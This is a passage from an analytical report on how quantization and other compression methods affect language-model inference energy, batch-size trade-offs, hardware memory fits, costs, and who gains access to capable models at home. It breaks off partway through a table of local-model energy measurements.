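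The chip uses part of the extra energy while it waits. It runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and the server's ordinary processor has to start each one. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect on time, but not on energy. An H100 took 14.8 milliseconds per token to run a 16-bit model with 7 billion parameters, although reading the weights and the cache should have taken only 4.0. Chen then recorded the sequence of kernels once and replayed it, which removes most of the starting delay, and the model ran 1.26 times as fast. On the L4, a cheaper chip with less than a tenth of the H100's memory bandwidth, reading data already took 81 per cent of the time, and replaying the kernels made almost no difference.

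Storing weights in fewer bits shortens only the time spent reading them. If 4-bit weights cut those 4.0 milliseconds to 1.1 and changed nothing else, the H100 would still take 11.9 milliseconds per token, a fifth less than before. So a fast chip can gain less from compression than a slow one, at least with software that leaves the fast chip idle part of the time.

Waiting also uses electricity. Delavande and colleagues put the idle power of an H100 at about 120 watts, while Verma's chip drew about 69 watts at rest. Adding 10 milliseconds of waiting at 120 watts to the ideal case raises the two figures by 1.2 joules each, to 3.1 and 1.7, and the saving drops from 72 to 44 per cent. *FCDC* (2026), which proposes a rival kind of hardware, gives an extreme example. For one part of prefill on an older NVIDIA chip, the measured energy was 20 to 1,800 times what a model of arithmetic and memory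 traffic predicted, mainly because the model left out the chip's baseline power.

Compressed weights also have to be unpacked. In the ideal case, 4-bit weights save 3.4 milliseconds of reading per token, so if unpacking takes longer than that at the same power, the compressed model uses more energy than the original. Unpacking in separate kernels also adds kernel launches. Delavande and colleagues add that chips read memory in fixed chunks of 32 to 64 bytes, so memory traffic may not shrink in proportion to the number of bits.

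Finally, a chip can draw more power when it works faster. When Delavande and colleagues switched from 32-bit numbers to shorter formats, prefill became up to 10 times as fast, but its energy use fell by a factor of 4 at most. The shorter formats use tensor cores, specialized arithmetic circuits that finish sooner but draw more power.

### Same number of bits, different software

Delavande and colleagues report the least favourable results for compression. They tested seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on an H100, in three floating-point formats and in the 8-bit and 4-bit formats of the bitsandbytes library. The prompts were chat messages of 200 to 4,000 tokens, and most answers were 10 to 300 tokens long. They repeated each request ten times. They counted the energy for a one-token answer as prefill energy and subtracted it from the energy for the whole answer to get decode energy.

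During decode, the 8-bit models often used two to three times as much energy per token as the same models in 32-bit floating point. The 4-bit models used about the same amount as the 32-bit ones, despite having an eighth as many bits per weight. Even switching from 32 to 16 bits, which needs no unpacking, barely changed the energy. This suggests that reading weights accounted for little of the energy used in this set-up, and therefore that no method of shrinking them could have saved much.

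Lower precision can save energy even when work is memory-bound. Verma measured a 36 per cent saving when decoding one request at a time, which is about as memory-bound as inference gets. Delavande and colleagues used the same type of chip, but their conclusion that lower precision saves energy only when work is compute-bound is too general. The results differ because of the software. Delavande and colleagues ran their models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, and the 8-bit format of bitsandbytes has to split off the outlier channels at every step. A fused kernel instead unpacks the weights and multiplies them in a single pass.

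Chen's tests on the L4 show how much the kernel matters for the same model at the same number of bits. All three compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 7B in the table have 4-bit weights.

| Version, with the kernels it used | Milliseconds per token | Speed relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 62.3 | 1.00 |
| NF4, bitsandbytes | 59.4 | 1.05 |
| AWQ, Marlin | 45.2 | 1.38 |
| GPTQ, ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 | 3.59 |

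The last version came close to the ideal. The Marlin kernel does well on other chips, but its developers originally tuned it for an older generation than the L4. Chen measured time rather than energy, so the figures indicate only roughly how much electricity each version would save. Still, they suggest that the saving from 4-bit weights varies between versions.

Compression can also increase energy use on small chips for robots and other devices outside data centres. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) reports that quantized models used more energy because they ran more slowly. The 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 used about as much energy as the 16-bit one at larger batch sizes, while the 4-bit version used more.

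### What the baseline hides

Basta also measured the energy use of the ten quantization configurations on four NVIDIA chips (H100, A100, A6000 and L4), with five models and four tasks. The best two, both 8-bit, used as little as a quarter of the energy of the uncompressed model when the answer was a single token. On long answers, one of them, EETQ, still used nearly half as much energy as the uncompressed model. The worst were the 4-bit versions of HQQ and Quanto, which relied on PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication instead of specialised kernels. They used about four times as much energy as the uncompressed model when generating 1,000 tokens from a one-token prompt.

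Basta used 32-bit originals as the baseline to separate the effects of quantization from those of 16-bit arithmetic, and left out vLLM to separate them from the effects of the serving software. Both choices make sense for comparing methods, but hardly anyone serves a large language model in 32 bits, and most developers publish their weights in 16 bits or fewer, so the results overstate what a user would gain.

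Suppose a 32-bit model uses 4 joules for some task and the compressed version uses 1. If the 16-bit version uses 2 joules, compression halves the energy people would otherwise have used, but if the 16-bit version also uses 1 joule, compression saves nothing. The second case is realistic for long prompts with short answers, because Delavande and colleagues found that 16-bit formats alone could cut prefill energy by up to a factor of four. Some of Basta's best results are therefore probably due as much to the switch from 32-bit arithmetic as to compression.

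Some results conflict even when the baseline is the same. Basta ranks the 8-bit format of bitsandbytes among the best two methods, while Delavande and colleagues found that it multiplied the energy used in decode. Both used the Transformers library and compared the format with 32-bit models. They agree about prefill, which dominated Basta's single-token tasks and showed the largest savings, but disagree about long answers, including on the H100. Different software versions could be responsible, but neither paper establishes this.

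Basta also concludes that running time is a reliable proxy for energy use, because the two correlated almost perfectly across methods (0.997 on average). This holds for large differences, since a method that takes four times as long as another will nearly always use more energy. Running time is less useful for comparing methods that differ by 10 or 20 per cent, the size of many savings in production software.

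### How the saving changes with batch size

Chung and colleagues ran the fairest test of 8-bit floating point (FP8), comparing models in FP8 with the same models in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, at the same batch sizes in vLLM. The arithmetic in these FP8 models is also in 8 bits, so the software has to round the activations in every layer.

| Batch size | FP8 used less energy | Range of energy differences | Median | FP8 was faster |
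|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 comparisons | 13% to 56% more | 30% more | 1 of 7 |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | 12% less to 32% more | 1% more | 11 of 13 |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | 29% less to no change | 11% less | 11 of 12 |

At small batch sizes, the extra rounding and scaling used more energy than FP8 saved. Larger batches gave the chip enough arithmetic to benefit from its faster 8-bit circuits. For a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters on eight H100s, FP8 began to save energy at a batch size between 16 and 32 requests. For Qwen3 Coder, with 480 billion parameters, FP8 increased energy use at every batch size because a limitation in vLLM forced the FP8 version to divide its work among the chips less evenly.

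The middle row of the table counts against using speed as a proxy for energy use. In batches of 17 to 64, FP8 was faster in 11 of 13 comparisons but used less energy in only 6.

Compressing only the weights has the opposite pattern. Verma's measurements for Qwen3 32B continue up to a batch size of 64.

| Batch size | 16-bit, joules per token | 4-bit AWQ, joules per token | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
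| 1 | 12.85 | 8.16 | 36% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 32% |
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.227 | 24% |

AWQ saves energy only on reading the weights, which accounts for a smaller share of the total energy in a large batch. The absolute saving falls from 4.7 joules per token at a batch size of 1 to 0.07 at a batch size of 64, a much faster decline than in the percentage saved.

At still larger batch sizes the advantage may disappear. The boundary between memory-bound and compute-bound work, B = Fb/2W, is proportional to the number of bytes per weight, b, so compressed weights reach it at a smaller batch size. NVIDIA's L40S chip performs up to 362 trillion 16-bit operations and moves 864 billion bytes per second, which puts the boundary at about 420 tokens for 16-bit weights and 118 for weights of 4.5 bits. By this calculation, the compressed model should still be about 1.6 times as fast at a batch size of 256.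 However, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) timed single matrix multiplications on that chip and found that 4-bit kernels were close to the ideal speed at small batch sizes, had a smaller advantage at 16 and had none by 256. Unpacking the weights is a likely reason, since it adds arithmetic when the chip's arithmetic units are already fully used.

Because these patterns are opposite, we cannot use a result for AWQ with a single user to predict how much energy FP8 will save in a busy data centre, or vice versa.

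NVFP4 may avoid the trade-off because it speeds up both the arithmetic and the reading. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested Qwen3 8B in vLLM on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Prompts had about 8,000 tokens and answers had at most 512, and the card handled up to eight requests at once.

| Format | Output tokens per second | Watt-hours per million output tokens | Saving |
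|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 260 | 403 | |
| 4-bit weights only | 314 | 325 | 19% |
| NVFP4 | 411 | 239 | 41% |

The prompts were at least 16 times as long as the answers, so much of the work was in prefill, where faster arithmetic helps most. NVFP4 might save less on short questions with long answers. It also lowered the GSM8K score from 89.0 to 87.1 per cent and a general-knowledge score from 77.3 to 75.1. The 41 per cent saving is still the largest over a 16-bit baseline in these energy measurements.

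The card's average power, calculated by multiplying speed by energy per token, was between 350 and 380 watts in all three formats, so the energy fell because the work took less time. With AWQ at a batch size of 64, most of the 24 per cent saving came from lower power. Verma's chip drew 446 watts with the original model and 357 with the compressed one. Dividing power by energy per token gives speeds of about 1,490 and 1,570 tokens per second, so the compressed model was only 6 per cent faster.

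### Removing layers and experts

All of these measurements concern quantization. None of the studies measured the energy use of a pruned model, so the claim that pruning saves energy is inferred from how the methods work. Ali and colleagues warned against this kind of inference.

Deleting whole layers is the compression method most likely to save energy. A model that loses 8 of its 32 layers has about a quarter fewer weights to read, a quarter less arithmetic and a quarter less cache. It also has about a quarter fewer kernels to start, an overhead that quantization leaves unchanged or increases. Such a model should use nearly a quarter less energy per token with ordinary software, if its answers are still good enough. Setting scattered weights to zero is much less likely to save energy, because it barely speeds up computation on most chips.

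Deleting experts from a mixture-of-experts model probably saves little energy when the model handles one request at a time, because the work per token stays the same. In a batch, different requests use different experts, and the chip may have to read most of them at every step. Deleting half the experts reduces the amount it has to read. The saving could be larger if the smaller model fits on fewer chips.

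### Using the memory that compression frees

Compression can also save energy indirectly, because the memory it frees can hold the KV caches of a larger batch. The benefit depends on how much memory the original model leaves free. Each 8,192-token request to Llama 3.1 8B needs about 1.07 gigabytes of cache, according to Chen's formula. The table shows how many such requests fit beside the weights, ignoring the software's other memory use.

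| Memory on the chip | 16-bit weights (16 GB) | 4-bit weights (4.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 7 requests | 18 requests |
| 80 GB | 59 requests | 70 requests |

The batch can grow to two and a half times its size on the smaller chip, but by less than a fifth on the larger one, because the model never took up much of the larger chip's memory. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up most of the memory on the 80-gigabyte chip when its weights are stored at 16 bits, leaving 16 gigabytes for the cache. Storing the weights at 4 bits leaves 62 gigabytes, enough for nearly four times as many requests.

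This helps explain why people disagree about the indirect route. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging inference by the energy it takes to produce tokens, compiles results from other reports and puts the direct saving from quantization at about 66 per cent per token. It treats batch sizes as largely unchanged because the KV cache remains the bottleneck. That is plausible when the weights take up a small part of the memory in use, or when the texts are very long. In those cases, compressing the cache is the better way to free memory. The 66 per cent figure is close to the ideal saving and well above the savings measured directly in vLLM, and the paper describes its evidence as directional.

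A company can also use the freed memory to run the model on fewer chips. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, found that splitting a fixed job between two chips raised its total energy by 29 per cent, and splitting it among four raised it by 55 per cent. The answers arrived sooner, but not by enough to offset the power used by the extra chips. These figures imply that compressing a model to run on one chip instead of two would save about 23 per cent, and on one instead of four about 36 per cent, not counting any direct effect of compression on energy use. The measurements are for one request at a time. With more requests, extra chips can save energy if they make room for much larger batches, as Chung and colleagues found for gpt-oss.

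Freed memory saves energy only if there are requests to fill it. A company with a queue of waiting users can use the space to run larger batches straight away, but a hospital that runs a model for a dozen doctors probably can't, however much memory is free.

### Compression beside other ways to save energy

Operators can save energy without changing the model's weights, and some ways of doing so save far more than compression does. The table lists measured comparisons of energy use for the chip alone.

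| Change | Conditions | Energy saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit to 4-bit weights (AWQ) | Qwen3 32B, batch sizes 1 to 64 | 24–36% per token | Verma |
| 16-bit to NVFP4 | Qwen3 8B, long prompts, up to 8 requests | 41% per token | Knoop and Holtmann |
| 16-bit to FP8 | batch sizes 65 to 256 | 11% per token (median) | Chung and colleagues |
| Plain PyTorch to vLLM | 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B, three kinds of requests | 38–73% in total | Fernandez and colleagues |
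| 32 billion to 8 billion parameters | Qwen3 in 16 bits, batch sizes 1 to 64 | 63–67% per token | Verma |
| One request at a time to 64 | Qwen3 32B in 16 bits | 98% per token | Verma |

Fernandez and colleagues estimated that better serving software cut energy use by 73 per cent for short chats, 72 per cent for longer conversations and 38 per cent for programming requests, which have long prompts and very short answers. The software packs the cache more tightly, handles larger batches and wastes less time starting kernels. The researchers measured energy for prompts and answers of various lengths on an A6000 chip, then used records of real requests to estimate the total for each workload. The 73 per cent figure is sometimes mistakenly used to argue for compression, although they ran everything in 16 bits and list reduced precision among the topics they left out.

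They also tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. It cut energy use by up to 29 per cent at small batch sizes but raised it by 26 per cent at a batch size of 128. Like 4-bit weights, speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and large batches leave little idle capacity.

Batching has by far the largest effect. For the three dense 16-bit models that Verma tested, increasing the batch size from 1 request to 64 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. But production servers rarely start from a single request, and a company that already runs large batches cannot repeat that saving. The remaining 10 to 40 per cent from compression may then be well worth having.

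Delavande and colleagues report that changing the serving software and the timing of requests together saved even more energy. Llama 3.1 8B used an average of 0.12 Wh per request when the Transformers library handled requests one at a time. Hugging Face's serving program, which adds new requests to a running batch as they arrive, cut this to 0.0096 Wh, or 12.5 times less. Sending the requests at fixed half-second intervals reduced it to 0.0011 Wh, about 100 times less than with the original setup.

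The last step is hard to reconcile with the chip's idle power. An idle H100 drawing 120 watts uses 60 joules in half a second, which is 0.017 Wh, or about 15 times the reported energy per request. Perhaps the measurement left out the time between requests, or several streams of requests were running at once. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the safer figure is the 12.5-fold improvement from better software and batching combined. A 70-billion-parameter model served this way on four H100s used only a fifth as much energy per request as the badly served 8-billion-parameter model.

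Compression lowers the energy of running a given model, but people often compress a model so that they can run a larger one, which can use more energy than a smaller uncompressed model. Qwen3 32B in 4 bits needs about 18 gigabytes for its weights, not much more than the 16 gigabytes of Qwen3 8B in 16 bits. Somebody with a 24-gigabyte card who wants the best answers would usually choose the larger model. In Verma's measurements, the larger model used 74 per cent more energy per token than the smaller one with a single request, and more than twice as much in batches of 64.

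The savings in the table also cover only the chip's energy per token, and the savings in total energy per answer are smaller. Google reports that accelerators use somewhat less than three fifths of the energy of a prompt. If the rest of the system uses energy in proportion to running time, the 24 per cent that AWQ saved at a batch size of 64 becomes about 16 per cent of the total, because the compressed model was only slightly faster. Longer answers can cancel most of the remaining saving. Lian and colleagues found that their larger model produced 14 per cent longer reasoning with 4-bit AWQ, which would reduce a saving of 16 per cent per token to about 4 per cent per answer.

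For agents, an even broader measure makes sense because an agent can fail and start again. *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs* (2026) reports that extra model calls and unfinished tasks can outweigh the energy saved by running a compressed model, but that the extra cache space from compression helps when requests compete for memory. It recommends that operators first rule out settings that are too slow or fail too often, then choose the one that uses the least energy per verified task, including the energy used in failed attempts.

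## Who gains access when models shrink

Premise 4 is that making capable models smaller and cheaper lets more people use them. Access can mean running a model on one's own machine, affording one that a company hosts, being free to study or change it, or getting good answers in one's own language. Compression helps most directly with the first, because a model that does not fit in a machine's memory will barely run on it. It does much less for somebody who already has a cheap hosted chatbot, and nothing for a Yoruba speaker whose model never learned to write Yoruba well.

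### Fitting a model into a home computer

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights raises the 4-bit figure to about 39. The KV cache needs additional memory, which for Llama 3.1 70B is 2.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens and 43 gigabytes for the longest text it can handle, about 131,000 tokens. This is two and a half times as much as the 8-billion-parameter version needs, because the larger model has 80 layers and the smaller one has 32.

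| Bits per weight | Weights | With a short text (8,192 tokens) | With the longest text | Smallest machine for a short text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 143 GB | 183 GB | 256 GB Mac Studio |
| 8 | 70 GB | 73 GB | 113 GB | 128 GB NVIDIA DGX Spark |
| 4 to 4.5 | 35–39 GB | 38–42 GB | 78–82 GB | two 32 GB RTX 5090 cards |
| 2.5 | 22 GB | 25 GB | 65 GB | one 32 GB RTX 5090 card |

The RTX 5090 is NVIDIA's top gaming card, and Epoch AI gave its price as under $2,500 in August 2025. A 70-billion-parameter model is slightly too large for the card's memory at 4 bits, usually the lowest precision that maintains good quality. The owner has to buy a second card, use a machine with more memory, or compress the model to 2 or 3 bits, which reduces quality much more.

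These buyers are short of memory, so a rise in its price can undo part of what they gain from compression. If the price per gigabyte doubles, memory for the 4-bit version of a model costs as much as memory for the 8-bit version did before.

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, can read about 273 gigabytes per second from its memory. When it writes a single answer, it has to read all 39 gigabytes of a 4-bit model for each token, so it can produce at most 7 tokens per second. That speed is tolerable for a short chat, but a reasoning answer of 7,000 tokens, about the average that Chung and colleagues measured, would take nearly 17 minutes.

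Mixture-of-experts models suit such machines better because the computer reads only their active weights for each token. For a model with 18 billion active parameters at 3.2 bits, that is about 7 gigabytes per token, which raises the same computer's limit to about 38 tokens per second and cuts the wait to about three minutes.

### What fits in late 2026

Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, lists the memory each version needs. The table uses six of its guides: *Inkling 2 Mini*, *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, *Mistral Large 4* and *Kimi K3*.

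| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory in the machine | Version that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 5 billion | 16 GB | 3-bit |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 24 GB | 4-bit |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion | 9 billion | 32 GB | 2-bit |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 128 GB | smallest 3-bit |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 256 GB | smallest 1-bit |
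| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | over 594 GB | 1-bit |

These are tight fits even for short texts, and longer texts need more memory. On a computer with 16 gigabytes, the 3-bit version of Inkling 2 Mini takes up 13 to 15 gigabytes, which leaves little for the operating system. Unsloth's recommended version is 17.6 gigabytes. The uncompressed model needs 24 gigabytes, so a 32-gigabyte computer can run it without compression.

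The "1-bit" label understates how many bits the files use per weight. Kimi K3's 594 gigabytes work out to 1.7, and the 93 gigabytes of the smallest GLM-5.3-Flash file work out to 2.3.

Unsloth judges its files mainly by top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which the compressed model and the original rank the same token first. It reports 91 per cent for a 1-bit version of Mistral Large 4 and 71 per cent for a 1-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash. A 3-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash reaches 87 per cent, but Unsloth describes it as 76 per cent smaller than the 642-gigabyte original. That would make it about 154 gigabytes, probably too large for the 128-gigabyte machine in the table.

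These are the publisher's own figures, and they measure agreement, which is different from ability. Unsloth concedes in describing its newest method that agreement on a single next token is a poor guide to real use, and it adds a test of whether two models keep agreeing for 32 tokens. It also reports that a 9.8-gigabyte, 2-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B wrote a working web page with one small bug. That result is encouraging for a file that would fit on many laptops, but it comes from a single task.

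Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026, shows the limit of compression. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The weights would have to shrink to 0.09 bits each to fit on a 32-gigabyte card, or 0.73 bits to fit on a 256-gigabyte Mac Studio, even without leaving room for a cache. No method that stores every weight separately can go below one bit, so somebody would have to delete much of the model to fit it on either machine.

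Its predecessor, Kimi K3, already comes in MXFP4, which leaves less to compress. Unsloth demonstrated the 1-bit version on four B200 data-centre chips, generating 36 tokens per second. Although people can download such a model, hardly anyone can run it at home.

### How far local models lag behind

People can run a model at home only if its developer publishes the weights, and compression does not influence that decision. The quality of the published models therefore limits what compression can offer.

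In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this limit in days. An open-weight model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks by the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights on 4 November.

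Other measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capabilities index for the first part of 2026, and *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall in real sessions with AI agents. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

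All these gaps concern models far too large for a home computer. In its latest estimate for a single gaming card, from August 2025, Epoch AI concluded that an RTX 5090 could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. It assumed 4-bit weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus 6.6 gibibytes for the cache and 2 for other needs. The best open-weight models of that size or smaller trailed the frontier by 6.3 to 7.4 months on three benchmark measures, and by 12.4 months on LM Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between answers.

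Epoch AI took the scores from published evaluations and did not test 4-bit copies, so its estimate probably leaves out some of the accuracy lost to compression. It also assumed texts of only 8,000 tokens. For the 20,000-token answers that some reasoning models produce, Epoch AI would allow 15 gibibytes for the cache, which lowers the limit from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. The limit would fall less for models that store their keys and values in less memory, as Llama 3.1 does.

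The same data allow a rough estimate of how much of this access is due to compression. With the same allowances, an RTX 5090 could hold about 11 billion parameters at 16 bits. The best model below that size in Epoch AI's list scored 42 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one below 40 billion scored 53. Closed models passed those scores in September 2024 and January 2025, respectively. By this comparison, compression brought the card's owner four to five months closer to the frontier. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the gain was three months at most. Compression therefore helped, but most of the progress on home computers came from developers training better small models.

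The gap may be wider for agent tasks. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 21.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of command-line work, according to Unsloth. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on version 4.0. The exact gap is uncertain because the versions differ, but the version change probably doesn't explain all of a threefold difference.

Many people want compressed models. Most of those made for home use come in GGUF, a file format that the free program llama.cpp can open on ordinary computers. Unsloth, which makes its versions of Qwen3.8 by post-training quantization alone, counted more than 5.1 million downloads of them in five days. The number of users is certainly smaller, because one person may download several sizes and automated systems may download the same file repeatedly. The count also doesn't measure how many users lacked access to a capable model before.

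### Buying a card or paying for a hosted model

For many people, a cheap hosted model is more useful than a compressed one run at home. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. The price of matching the best models of 2023 also fell by a factor of about 1,000.

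Demirer and colleagues attribute the low prices of open-weight models largely to competition. Any company with enough chips can download the weights and sell access, whereas most closed models come from a single seller. The number of hosting companies they had observed on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and at least ten companies offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open-weight models.

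Compression probably explains little of the difference between open and closed models, because the developers of closed models can compress theirs too. It may well have helped make both kinds cheaper.

The discount is now much smaller at the top of the market. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. The 90 per cent figure is a 2025 average across models of varying ability, so it does not measure the saving on the best model available.

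The table shows how long $2,500, the upper limit of Epoch AI's price for an RTX 5090 graphics card, would pay for use of the hosted model at Kimi's prices. It assumes that a person asks 20 questions a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input. The last row instead uses the token counts from Hausfather's eight weeks of heavy agent use and assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price.

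| Use | Cost of the hosted model | Time until it reaches $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 short answers a day (500 tokens each) | $51 a year | 49 years |
| 20 reasoning answers a day (7,000 tokens each) | $526 a year | nearly 5 years |
| Heavy agent use | about $970 in 8 weeks | about 5 months |

Buying a graphics card to save money on ordinary chat makes no sense, even before counting the rest of the computer and the electricity. The hosted model is also far more capable than any model that fits on the card. Running a model locally may save money for people who already own a suitable computer and need not buy a card, or for heavy users of agents if a smaller model can do their work.

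Lower prices have not brought most of OpenRouter's paying customers to open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that these models consistently accounted for less than 30 per cent of tokens, and that their share had fallen since August 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and one of its investors, put the share at about a third by late 2025. Many customers may therefore be paying more for something the benchmarks don't measure. But these customers are mostly developers with a means of payment, so their choices are a poor guide to what a student without a bank card would choose.

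Access to a hosted model can also be limited or withdrawn. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. The company planned to publish the weights a week later so that others could host the model. A person who runs a compressed model on a laptop doesn't depend on a host's capacity and can keep using the same version after a company withdraws it.

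Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. A clinic, for example, may have to do so because it is not allowed to send patients' records to an outside company. One consumer card can serve several people at once. Knoop and Holtmann measured 411 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, which would give eight doctors about 50 each. The clinic would still have to find out whether a model of that size is good enough for its work.

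### Studying and adapting a model

Researchers who want to look inside a model need its weights, which hosted services for closed models don't provide. Once the weights are public, compression can determine which laboratories can use them. A university with one server of eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, too little to load the 8-bit original of Mistral Large 4, which takes 1.1 terabytes. The 3-bit versions need only 435 to 500 gigabytes.

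Because compression flips some of a model's answers, results from the compressed model don't automatically apply to the original. This matters a lot to anyone publishing claims about how often Mistral Large 4 makes a particular kind of error, but little to a student learning how language models work.

Compression saves even more memory when people adapt a model. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and the running averages that guide each adjustment. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes. An engineer can instead compress the model to 4 bits, which requires no gradient training, then freeze it and train a small set of added weights. If these number 1 per cent of the original, training them takes about 11 gigabytes, and the total is about 50 gigabytes before counting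 the activations.

People with harmful aims gain the same freedom, because they can remove a model's safeguards and run it where no company can monitor them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

### Language, connections and computing capacity

Compression at best preserves a model's ability in a language, and the evidence conflicts on whether it harms some languages more than others. When a developer builds a model with strong support for many languages, as Mistral did with the 160 or more in Mistral Large 4, compression can let more machines run it. But people with ordinary computers still have to use much smaller models, which may work less well in their language.

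Access is also harder for speakers of languages that need more tokens. If a model's vocabulary splits a sentence into twice as many tokens in one language as in English, speakers of that language pay twice as much for a hosted answer and wait twice as long for a local one. Quantization makes each token cheaper and faster to generate in every language, but it does not change this ratio.

According to the IEA, 60 per cent of people live in countries that have 9 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. The remaining countries have about 15 times as much capacity per person. Compression can help a small national data centre or a university get more out of its chips, but cutting each model's memory use to a quarter will not close a 15-fold gap in capacity per person.

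A shortage of data centres does not by itself prevent people from using hosted models, because the models can run on computers abroad. More than half of OpenRouter's usage comes from outside the United States, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, who inferred location from billing addresses. Relying on foreign companies brings other problems, such as prices in dollars, the need for an accepted means of payment, and the risk that a company or government will cut off the service.

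Hosted chat can work over a slow internet connection because the text of a 500-token answer takes up only about 2 kilobytes. The recommended version of Inkling 2 Mini is 17.6 gigabytes, as large as nearly nine million such answers, and takes about eight hours to download at 5 megabits per second. Local models are therefore most useful where the connection is missing or often fails, provided someone can download the file once or bring it on a drive.

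Such places may also lack reliable electricity and people who can maintain the equipment. Installing a model has become easier. *A beginner's guide to Local AI with Inkling, Qwen, and Unsloth* (2026), by the hardware seller GPU Partner, describes a home set-up that a whole household can share, but it is aimed at households that own a powerful computer. A rural school with one old laptop can probably run only a model with a few billion parameters at 4 bits. The school gains from compression only if that model is useful for teaching in the pupils' language.

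## Energy use on personal computers compared with data centres

Compression can make a model small enough to run on a personal computer, but that computer may use more electricity per answer than a data centre would. If so, widening access in this way would weaken the case that compression saves energy.

### Serving one person at a time

A personal computer usually handles one request at a time, so all the energy used to read the model's weights goes to a single user. Adolf calculates this energy for one token from a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, using 2017 figures for memory chips. Reading the 35 gigabytes of weights takes about 1.1 joules from the stacked memory of a data-centre chip and about 3.9 joules from ordinary graphics memory. If the server generates text for 32 people at once, each person's share is about 0.03 joules, less than a hundredth of the home user's 3.9.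 Newer memory uses less energy, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Personal computers also use energy while idle. Geerling measured less than 10 watts for an idle Mac with Apple's M3 Ultra chip (*1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*) and reported around 30 watts for an idle small desktop with NVIDIA's GB10 chip (*Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*). A computer drawing 10 watts all day uses 240 Wh, about as much as 700 chat answers from a hosted model. This idle energy counts against local AI only if the owner leaves the computer on to keep the model available.

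A home computer also has some advantages. Laptop chips draw little power, the owner has often already paid for the machine, and it needs no cooling plant. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) assumes a cooling overhead of 2 per cent for a Mac Studio and a total overhead of 25 per cent for a data centre. On those figures, the home user would save about 18 per cent of the energy. This is useful but much smaller than the effect of batching, which changes energy use by a factor of ten or more.

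### Measurements on graphics cards and small devices

Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card. Each model answered 15 prompts three times, with answers ranging from one-line facts to long explanations. The models ran in Ollama, a free program for home use, in its default compressed formats. The researchers measured the card's power draw twice a second but did not measure that of the rest of the computer.

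| Model | Joules per token | Joules per prompt | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.275 | 99 | 329 |
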